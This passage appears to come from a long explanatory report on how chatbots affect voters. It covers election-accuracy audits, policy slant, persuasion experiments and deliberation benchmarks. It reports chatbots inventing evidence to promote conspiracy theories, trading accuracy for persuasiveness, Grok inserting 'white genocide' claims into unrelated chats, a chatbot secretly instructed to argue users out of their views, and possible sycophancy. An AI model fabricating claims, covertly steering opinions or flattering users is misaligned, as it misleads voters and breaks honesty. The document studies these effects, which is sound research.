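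Other audits give quite different error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. States United's *AI and Elections* found that accuracy was improving, but answers were often incomplete, and the AI services directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. The audits used different questions and grading methods, so no single figure describes how often chatbots are wrong about elections.

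These errors don't contradict the British trials. Claims about climate change or crime remain true for years and are repeated by many sources, whereas registration deadlines differ between states and change from one election to the next. A chatbot might improve a voter's knowledge of immigration and still give her the wrong registration deadline. Unlike the trials, the audits also included no comparison, so they don't show how often the same voter would have been misinformed by an ordinary search or a neighbor.

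### Slant in answers about policy

An accurate answer can also favor one side. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for slant before Sweden's September 2026 election. The researchers combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and worded each request neutrally, favorably and unfavorably. Another LLM graded the 148,302 responses on a scale from entirely in favor of the proposal to entirely against it. For the neutral requests, the researchers then compared the responses with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties.

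All six models came out closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says we cannot conclude that the models support any party. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a similar American study, which found that all the models it tested leaned towards the Democrats.

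Closeness to a party is an unreliable measure of slant here. The parties had to agree or disagree with every proposal, mildly or completely, while a model could be neutral. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every proposal would score closest to whichever party most often chose the milder answers, whatever that party believed. The "neutral" requests also may not have been neutral. In the paper's example, the model has to write an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. Such wording could help explain why no model opposed any proposal in most of its responses.

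Comparing the models avoids much of this problem because they all received the same requests. ChatGPT's model wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote mostly one-sided text in favor of 50. It was also clearly more conservative than the others on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (in favor), it averaged 1.2 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged about 0. It averaged −0.5 on introducing a third legal gender, while the others averaged 0.8. A tendency to argue for whatever the request proposed can't explain the result on legal gender, because Grok leaned against that proposal.

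A Swede who asked Grok for a speech on migration would probably have received different arguments from one who asked Claude, and neither would have seen the other's speech. But when a request took a side, all six models usually followed it, so the user's wording could easily outweigh these differences between models. The study tested single requests with no earlier conversation, so it did not measure slant that adapts to the user's politics. Bruinsma and colleagues also did not show the texts to voters, and they leave the effect on votes to further research.

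## Political persuasion by chatbots

Researchers have tested whether slanted text changes minds by having people talk to chatbots instructed to persuade them. These chatbots often succeed, which can improve or worsen people's judgment. Suppose a voter stops supporting a rent cap because a chatbot told her that landlords in another city sold their properties after a similar cap was introduced. If the story is true and typical, the chatbot informed her as well as persuading her. But she would have had what looked like the same good reason to change her mind if the chatbot had invented the story.

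### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it, and to rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Participants then spent about eight minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo. In the treatment group, the model had instructions to argue against the theory and respond to the participant's own evidence. In the control group, it discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

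Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 20%. In the first of two experiments, it fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and two months later it had not detectably recovered. Belief also fell, though by less, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. Many psychologists would have expected the attempt to fail because, on a common view, conspiracy theories satisfy a need for control or certainty, so facts can't dislodge them.

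The chatbot's claims were also accurate. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from sample conversations as true and one as misleading. About 25 participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, and the chatbot did not detectably reduce their belief in it. That is the right pattern, but the sample is small.

The paper's journal, *Science*, issued an expression of concern about it in 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added extra rows to the public data. In their corrected data archive, the main analyses include 2,044 people instead of 2,190 and still show a drop of about 20% in belief in conspiracy theories that lasted two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI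 chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

Later trials suggest that the arguments matter more than who makes them or how they are framed. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation and found that the effect persisted in most of them. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Arguments tailored to their values worked no better than arguments tailored to the claims, but both worked better than telling people that the claim was wrong.

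### Arguing for the false side

In these trials the chatbot nearly always argued for the side with better evidence, so we can't tell from them whether people respond to the truth or to anything that resembles evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly chose whether the chatbot would argue for or against it. An LLM with web access rated about nine in ten of the theories as false.

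In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against one. Chance could easily explain the difference in size between these effects. The standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and about as effectively. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from planes to control behavior rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. On average, participants who heard the case for their theory rated the arguments as stronger than participants who heard the case against theirs did.

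The truth did have some advantages. Among people who heard arguments against a theory, 16% changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favor. When a second conversation rebutted the chatbot's false claims, average belief fell below its starting level, and the person worried about chemicals from planes ended at 10%.

People were also more careful about what they would repeat in public. In the fourth experiment, participants drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory cut the share who would probably post in its favor by 24 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by at most 9. People may still have some doubts about a claim they have just accepted, or they may worry about looking foolish.

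In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its arguments against conspiracy theories remained about as persuasive as before, at 11.0 points, but the effect of its arguments for them fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. In about 15% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did promote the theory, its arguments had 64% of their earlier effect. A chatbot can mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out the context.

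The fourth experiment used four more advanced models, which were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude raised belief the most, although 41% of its claims in favor of conspiracy theories were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's.

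### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Conspiracy theories are an unusual test because most of them are false, whereas each side of an ordinary political question has some true things to say. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covered 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 LLMs, and rated it again. The LLM argued for a position the researchers had assigned. Participants could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average agreement between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

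Talking to a chatbot was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. This effect faded more than the change in conspiracy beliefs did, perhaps because people keep hearing other arguments about politics.

Hackenburg and colleagues then varied four things that might make a chatbot more persuasive. One was the model's size, measured by the computing power used to train it. Another was training for persuasion. They trained some models to imitate 9,000 especially persuasive conversations. For others, they used a second model to rate a dozen or more possible replies at each turn, and the chatbot sent the one rated most likely to persuade.

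The study also tested personalization by giving the LLM the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions details such as age and party. This added only about 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. Microtargeting, which many people fear, therefore seems less dangerous than a good general-purpose argument, at least with the kinds of personal data used here.

The last factor was the instructions. The researchers told the LLMs to use one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which a campaigner draws out the voter's own experiences. Providing facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the LLMs were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than that simple instruction, though human campaigners might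 be better at them than LLMs.

The number of factual claims in a conversation seems to explain much of this. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, so part of the pattern may be due to something else that changed with it, such as a more confident tone. But the pattern fits the conspiracy trials, in which arguments about specific evidence worked and appeals to values added nothing.

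### The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy

The researchers also checked 466,769 of the LLMs' claims, mostly with another LLM whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. Several of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
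|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Picking the reply expected to persuade most (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −16 points for the newer GPT-4o |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | No clear change | +4.9 points |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.8 points | Higher |

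The last row is an exception to the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The loss of accuracy seems to come from particular methods, above all instructing the model to give more evidence. With that instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. One plausible reason is that it ran out of accurate claims to make and continued with inaccurate ones.

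False claims might persuade people because an invented statistic can fit the argument perfectly, or they might be a side effect of making so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that they are a side effect, since telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. In the conspiracy experiments, requiring accuracy did weaken the case for the theory, even when GPT-4o was arguing for it, so lies may be more useful when the truth offers little support.

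Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive options would move opinions by about 16 points, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 factual claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A user would therefore see about 16 accurate claims instead of 5, and about 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1, with no easy way to tell them apart.

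Even if all the claims were true, she could put too much weight on them. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that a rent cap would reduce building. A chatbot gives her ten pieces of evidence that it would, and she treats each as 1.2 times as likely to come up if the cap really does reduce building. If the pieces are independent, her odds should be multiplied by

1.2¹⁰ = 6.2

which takes her from 50% to 86%. That would be reasonable if she had come across the evidence by chance. But a chatbot with instructions to argue against the cap would have found ten pieces of evidence whether or not the cap reduces building. Their number tells her almost nothing, and if she has nothing else to go on, she should stay close to 50%.

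The voter could still learn something from the quality of the evidence. A chatbot that has to tell the truth will usually make a weaker case for a false conclusion than for a true one. This happened when researchers told GPT-4o to be accurate about conspiracy theories. If the chatbot can make things up, a false conclusion can sound just as well supported as a true one. The voter is responding to apparent reasons in both cases, but this tends to lead her towards the truth only when the chatbot has to be truthful.

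### Eight weeks of covert arguments

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a topic with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. A company that wanted to influence its users would have to do it while they were using the chatbot for other tasks, such as planning trips or writing emails. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Those claims were easy to notice, but a company could be more subtle.

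Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtle form of persuasion. They built a chatbot service, with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's existing opinion on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could bring up the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot during this period. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had one conversation about basic income with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

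The eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 SD towards the chatbot's side. On the test the researchers had planned, the margin of error only just excludes zero. The one open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated a question about a payment of $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot measure. Covert persuasion would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation by 21.

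The effect was small partly because the covert group saw few mentions of basic income. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in that group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. Even so, 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Basic income was supposed to be easy to bring up because people often ask about jobs and money. By comparison, only 0.3% of conversations were about immigration and 0.04% about abortion.

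But low exposure doesn't explain most of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one conversation with the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the chatbot had no effect on anyone else, the average effect on those it reached was roughly

0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067 SD

or 0.068 with unrounded figures. That is twice the overall effect but still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard its arguments more than twice as often as those with few openings, and they were no more persuaded.

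The covert arguments were also short. Sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in a typical open one. In an earlier test on the same service, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar instructions to favor it. Their opinions moved by 0.17 SD, so such instructions can have a larger effect when the whole conversation is about the subject.

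The timing of the survey probably exaggerates the gap as well. The open group answered right after their conversation, whereas many people in the covert group had last heard an argument days or weeks earlier. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o, it would be about 0.14 SD after a month, or four times the covert effect instead of ten. Velez and colleagues had planned a later survey but canceled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

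Although the chatbot was restrained, the covert group rated it as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company whose chatbot pushed harder would persuade more people but also drive more of them away. This is plausible for a service with good competitors. However, the users did not use the chatbot less during the eight weeks, and people who have years of conversations stored with one company may be slower to leave.

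### Elections and people who ask

The study covered one issue that few Americans have strong views about. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election, where people have already heard most of the arguments. They did not test this, and some features of a real campaign could make the effects larger. A company could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to, or political groups could plant slanted material in the sources the model searches. Even an effect of 1 point could decide a close race, although the margin of error on that estimate runs from about −2 to 4 points.

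The experiment also provides little evidence about people who raise politics themselves. Velez and colleagues cite data from Anthropic showing that elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. Many people could still have such conversations, because someone who talks to a chatbot 200 times a year and asks about the ballot once also has a share of 0.5%. Adam Johnson, the designer who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, had far more exposure than anyone who came across a passing remark about basic income. If his chatbot had taken a side, the open conversation would be a better guide to its influence.

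Velez and colleagues expect such users to be hard to persuade because they tend to follow politics closely. That may be true of most, but people also ask chatbots about the parts of the ballot they know least about. A voter with firm views on the president may have none on a rent measure. The evidence here also comes from chatbots instructed to take a side, and ordinary chatbots may shift people's views less, or in both directions.

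### Evidence or the appearance of evidence

One could see these results as good news about human reason, because people changed their minds when they heard specific evidence, even about theories that mattered to them, while personal data and appeals to values added little. People also had some sense of what the chatbot was doing. In the basic income study, they rated the open conversation as far more biased than a neutral chat, but it still shifted their views. They may have underestimated its influence, like the people who kept believing a flattering chatbot despite a warning label. But it is also reasonable to accept a good argument from someone who obviously wants to persuade you.

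The less favorable reading is that chatbots exploit people's habit of trusting those who can produce many relevant facts. In most conversations this habit is sound, because someone who can produce 20 relevant facts has studied the subject, and inventing them on the spot would be difficult and embarrassing. An LLM can produce 20 in seconds for either side. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a related experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong".

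The evidence supports parts of both readings. People respond to reasons, but mostly to how relevant and plausible they look, because no one can check 20 claims during a nine-minute chat. Participants in Landes and colleagues' study rejected the idea that a laptop might resent a low price, but they could judge that without looking anything up. An invented study of rent control is much harder to detect. So whether persuasion informs people depends largely on whether the chatbot is accurate, and on whether it would have said the same things if the other side were right.

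Accuracy helps most on factual questions, where the facts support one side. On basic income or rent control, two honest chatbots could each make a strong case for opposing sides and move similar voters in opposite directions. Each voter would know more, but her new opinion would depend on which chatbot she happened to use. That is a poor result by the standard of coherence, unless the facts she learned are the ones most relevant to her values.

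Fact-checking would help with a chatbot's false claims. Liao and Sundar found that a verification tool made people more skeptical, and the corrections in the conspiracy experiments more than reversed the harm. But in those experiments, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them and supplied the correction immediately. With either remedy, a voter would still not learn which true facts the chatbot had left out.

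## Comparing chatbot conversations with citizens' deliberation

A voter in a deliberative poll meets people who disagree with her and who have good reason to mention facts that a chatbot might leave out. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes deliberative polling as a standard for chatbots. The paper argues that if talking to a chatbot changes people's views in much the same way as deliberation does, that is some reason to think the chatbot's influence is good.

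### How a deliberative poll works

Ordinary polls record what the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* calls "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines". One opinion among millions makes almost no difference, so most people have little reason to study the issues.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll in which 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019. Before the event, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). They received a booklet with arguments for and against each proposal, which experts with opposing views had checked. They then met in groups of about 13, with moderators trained not to reveal their own opinions, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. There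 were no votes or shows of hands, and participants rated the proposals again at the end in a confidential questionnaire, which reduced the pressure to follow the group. A control group of 844 people answered the questionnaires without the booklet or the discussions.

The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed on 22 of the 26 proposals that had divided the parties most sharply, while the control group barely changed. Both parties moved toward the other's position. Republican support for protecting people whose parents had brought them to the country illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%, and Democratic support for a government-funded bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21%. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less divisive proposals.

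Hewitt and colleagues' main reason for using deliberative polls as a standard is that people can disagree about whether the newborn bond is a good idea and still agree that the poll was a fair way to reconsider it. They add that participants hear facts they would otherwise have missed, and that any who change their minds do so mostly because they recognize good reasons. Such a standard would be very useful for questions of value, which have no agreed answers to check against.

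### How the benchmark compares shifts

DeliberationBench uses 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Just over half concern the behavior of AI chatbots, and the rest cover taxes and benefits, voting rules, and energy and climate. Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans online, gave each person the proposals on one of 12 topics, and recorded their ratings before and after a conversation with one of six LLMs. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the topic, usually for about ten minutes. They opened with an editable message asking the model to be a discussion partner and help them explore their own views. Unlike the models in most persuasion experiments, these had no instructions to argue for a side. The other quarter, the control group, chatted about travel.

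The benchmark compares average shifts, not individual ones, because different people took part in the polls and the chats. Here is an invented example with four proposals:

| Proposal | Shift after deliberation | Shift after chats |
|---|---|---|
| Cap yearly rent increases at 3% | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Make city buses free | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Tax empty homes | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Allow taller buildings near stations | +1.2 | +0.4 |

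A correlation measures how closely the two columns go together, from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (a perfect match). Each column here averages zero, so the calculation is short. Multiply the two shifts for each proposal and add up the results, which gives 0.88. Then divide by the square root of the two columns' sums of squares multiplied together:

correlation = 0.88 / √(3.2 × 0.34) = 0.84

The correlation is high even though the chats moved opinion the opposite way from deliberation on buses and empty homes, because those shifts were small and the large ones went the same way. It also doesn't depend on the overall size of the shifts, which for rent and buildings were only a third as large after the chats as after deliberation. It would still be 0.84 if every shift in the last column were half a point higher, in which case support for all four proposals would rise after the chats, including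 the two that deliberation had made less popular. A high correlation therefore doesn't rule out a chatbot that makes people keener on whatever they discuss with it.

A correlation of 0.84 could easily be luck with only four proposals. Luck is less likely with 65, though some of them overlap. For example, three propose the same voting system for local, state and congressional elections.

### Similar directions

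Opinions tended to shift in similar directions after chats and after deliberation. This association was statistically significant for both the general policy proposals (p = 0.02) and the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group, who had chatted about travel, showed no significant association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), so discussing the topic seems to explain the association. However, the control group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 in the main group, so the same association would have been harder to detect.

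The association also held within groups of people who shared a party or a starting opinion. About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the chat had changed their views. Their ratings moved in either direction by an average of 0.94 points for general policy and 1.30 for chatbots, but part of that is probably because people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice.

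The six models had similar effects. Their effects differed significantly on only one topic, emissions targets, and 12 independent tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 11% of the time. But participants rated the models quite differently. They found DeepSeek V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable. They rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of these qualities, although it was about as influential as the rest.

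Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this similarity may ease fears that particular models have peculiar political effects. But only about 43 people discussed any one topic with any one model, so the experiment could have missed sizable differences between models. The models tested are also well behind the ones people use now. If chatbots do all push people the same way, any mistake they share will affect nearly everyone who uses one.

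### Opposite effects on disagreement

Average opinion and the spread of opinion can change independently. Suppose four voters rate a rent cap at 2, 4, 6 and 8, for an average of 5. The average stays at 5 whether they move closer together, to 3, 4, 6 and 7, or further apart, to 1, 4, 6 and 9.

In the real data, people's ratings seem to have become more spread out after the chats and less spread out after deliberation. The standard deviation rose by 0.11 points after chats about general policy and by 0.10 after chats about chatbots, but fell by 0.13 after deliberation. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points after deliberation and hardly changed after the chats (+0.03).

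The evidence that chats increase disagreement is fairly weak. The increase was statistically significant on its own, but not clearly different from the change among people who talked about travel (p = 0.07).

Deliberation may not have caused all of the fall that followed it, either. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analyzed the 2023 poll on chatbots, including its participants from outside the United States. On a typical question, the variance of opinion (the square of the standard deviation) fell by 9.3% among people who deliberated and by 5.8% among people who only answered the survey twice. In a similar poll in 2022, variance fell less among those who deliberated than among those who did not, and it rose on 39% of the questions. Deliberation can increase disagreement as well as reduce it, so a chatbot that leaves people further apart has not necessarily failed.

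The difference in partisan gaps is more convincing, because the control group in 2019 hardly moved. Hewitt and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, but it fits their suggestion that sycophancy is to blame, since a chatbot that agrees with everyone would give Democrats and Republicans no reason to move closer together. They did not test this explanation, and their opening message may also have contributed, because a model asked to help someone explore her own views may not raise other people's.

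Goyal and colleagues propose another sign of deliberation: changes in how people rank from most to least supportive of a proposal. If everyone moves towards the middle by the same proportion, the ranking stays the same. If people reconsider, some supporters should end up less favorable than some former skeptics. On 41 of the 44 questions in the 2023 poll, the ranking changed more among those who deliberated than in the control group. Careless answers would also change the ranking, so this doesn't prove that people thought carefully. Hewitt and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could check whether the chats had a similar effect.

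### Whether a matching direction shows a good process

Hewitt and colleagues' benchmark measures the direction in which views change, although they describe it as judging the process. A chatbot secretly instructed to argue for whichever side had gained support in the relevant poll, inventing statistics where necessary, could therefore score extremely well. Deliberation gives a result authority because of how people arrived at it, and the same result lacks that authority if a chatbot produces it by other means.

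None of the six models had such instructions. A plausible explanation for the match is that the polls and the chatbots introduced people to many of the same arguments. In Dallas, Democrats worried about the cost of some progressive proposals when the country was already deep in debt. A chatbot would probably also mention the cost of a bond for every newborn. If so, the match is evidence that the chatbots passed on relevant considerations, and evidence against the fear that their influence is arbitrary.

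It doesn't show that they presented those considerations fairly. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a post about the benchmark, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt accept that a model could move users in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model leaves people with true beliefs and represents different viewpoints fairly.

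### Biases in the polls themselves

The standard also depends on deliberative polls being reasonably neutral, which some critics doubt. The judge Richard Posner suspected that enthusiasts for deliberation mostly wanted different political outcomes. In *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) looked for a pattern in 65 survey statements on which participants in earlier polls from several countries had significantly changed their views. Opinion tended to move towards cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist values. Asking strangers to look for the common good might encourage this, and some conservative views, such as that people are responsible for their own misfortunes, are awkward to express in a mixed group.

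The sample was small and left out every statement on which opinion had not changed. The shifts were also strongest on factual statements, so participants may just have learned something. But such a bias would be a particular problem for DeliberationBench because LLMs may share it, as the American study cited by Bruinsma and colleagues suggests. If deliberation and chatbots both pushed people to the left, their shifts could match even if neither had improved anyone's judgment.

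A general push to the left doesn't fit the 2019 results very well, though. Average support for the newborn bond fell in both parties, and so did support for a lower corporate tax rate. Both proposals are in the benchmark, so a chatbot that always favored the left would match the poll on the tax but not on the bond.

Chance affects the polls too. Goyal and colleagues studied the transcripts of 116 small-group discussions from a 2021 event and found that groups whose members spoke more favorably about a proposal moved further towards it. This was true even of members who had said nothing about it. The link was stronger when speakers supported their points with examples, which is encouraging, but the findings suggest that people's opinions depend partly on who else is in their group. Averaging over many groups reduces this problem, but Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that they must assume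 another random sample of citizens would have shifted in roughly the same way.

### What opponents contribute

A chatbot could replace most of a deliberative poll if people need only good information and a prompt to think about it. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues examined something close to this in 2017 in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*. They randomly assigned several hundred constituents of two US senators to discuss immigration reform online with other residents of their state, to work through the same videos and tradeoffs alone with a questionnaire, or just to have access to the information. Thinking alone had clear benefits, but discussion had almost twice the overall effect on a range of measures that included knowledge, satisfaction and reported changes of mind. Many of these measures relied on self-reports, so the result doesn't show that participants' final opinions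 were twice as good.

A conversation with a chatbot falls somewhere between a questionnaire and a citizens' deliberation. A chatbot can answer an argument, which a questionnaire can't, but the user doesn't have to justify herself to anyone her vote will affect. When groups in Dallas discussed immigration, some participants talked about relatives or friends who were living in the country illegally. Fishkin and colleagues argue that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to explain their views to others.

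Meeting opponents also made people feel warmer toward them. Democrats' average warmth rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings did not change. A chatbot can explain what Republicans think, but it can't show a Democrat that the Republican across the table is willing to listen. An AI that mediated between people might preserve more of this effect than one that people talked to instead of each other.

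Still, the absence of opponents may not explain why the chats didn't narrow the partisan gap. The voters in Dallas also had a whole weekend, vetted briefings and access to experts, while the chatbot users had ten minutes. To isolate the effect of opponents, researchers would have to give people the same information and time to talk with either a chatbot or each other.

### Why a perfect match is not the goal

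Hewitt and colleagues warn developers not to train models to match the benchmark. A correlation near zero or below would concern them, but they don't consider a perfect correlation ideal. A chatbot might sometimes influence people better than a poll did, for instance by telling them something the poll's participants never heard. Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left immigration out of the benchmark because the relevant information had changed within a few years. If new research showed that a rent cap reduced building much less than experts had believed, an honest chatbot might move voters away from an old poll's result, and training for a match would penalize it for doing so.

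Training a model to reproduce the results of deliberative polls would also undermine the main argument for using them as a standard, which is that nobody decides in advance where opinion should end up. The training would set a target opinion for every proposal and reward whatever moved users towards it, including flattery and invented evidence. Developers may be more tempted to train models this way if the benchmark becomes cheaper to run. Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to test new models on simulated users and recruit real people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. A developer could run the same simulation thousands of times to train a model.

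## The Habermas Machine as a mediator in group deliberation

An AI could also mediate between people who disagree, so that each of them still has to deal with the others' opinions. Researchers at Google DeepMind built such a system, the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, in their summary, expected agreement to emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 5,734 people in the UK. The machine imitates a mediator who meets each side privately and then proposes wording that everyone might accept, and the members of a group never talk to each other.

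### How the machine writes a statement

Most groups had five members. They received a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each member spent five minutes writing an opinion in private. An LLM then drafted 16 "group statements" from these opinions. A second, smaller model used each member's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner before anyone had voted.

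It repeated this process to produce a few winning drafts. The members ranked these themselves, and the same voting rule picked the group's statement. Each member then wrote a critique of it, again in private. The machine used the critiques to draft revised statements, which the members ranked. Finally, they chose between the best original and the best revision. Each question took about 15 minutes.

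The researchers had trained the first model on statements that earlier participants rated highly, and the second on earlier participants' rankings. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that the simulated election contributed more to people's endorsement than any other part of the system.

### Five neighbors and three statements

The choice of voting rule matters too. Suppose five neighbors discuss rents, and the machine offers them three statements:

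- A: The city should cap all rents.
- B: The city should cap rents but exempt new buildings.
- C: The city should not cap rents but should help poorer tenants pay.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three neighbors | A | B | C |
| Two neighbors | B | C | A |

The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so A wins. Sometimes no statement beats all the others, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its narrowest victory. In this case, A is the favorite of three of the five neighbors but the last choice of the other two, while nobody ranks B last, so it would be odd to call A common ground.

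Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, make this objection formally and propose a different test, the proportional veto core. Under this test, a minority's power to block a statement grows with its size. Members who make up a share t of the group can block a statement if there are others that they all like better, and these make up more than 1 − t of the statements available. The two neighbors are 2/5 of the group, so they need more than 3/5 of the statements. They both prefer B and C to A, which is 2/3, so they can block A:

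2/3 > 1 − 2/5

All five neighbors prefer B to C, so together they can block C. Nobody can block B, because the three who prefer A to B would need to prefer more than 2/5 of the statements to it, and A is only 1/3 of them. B is therefore the only statement that passes.

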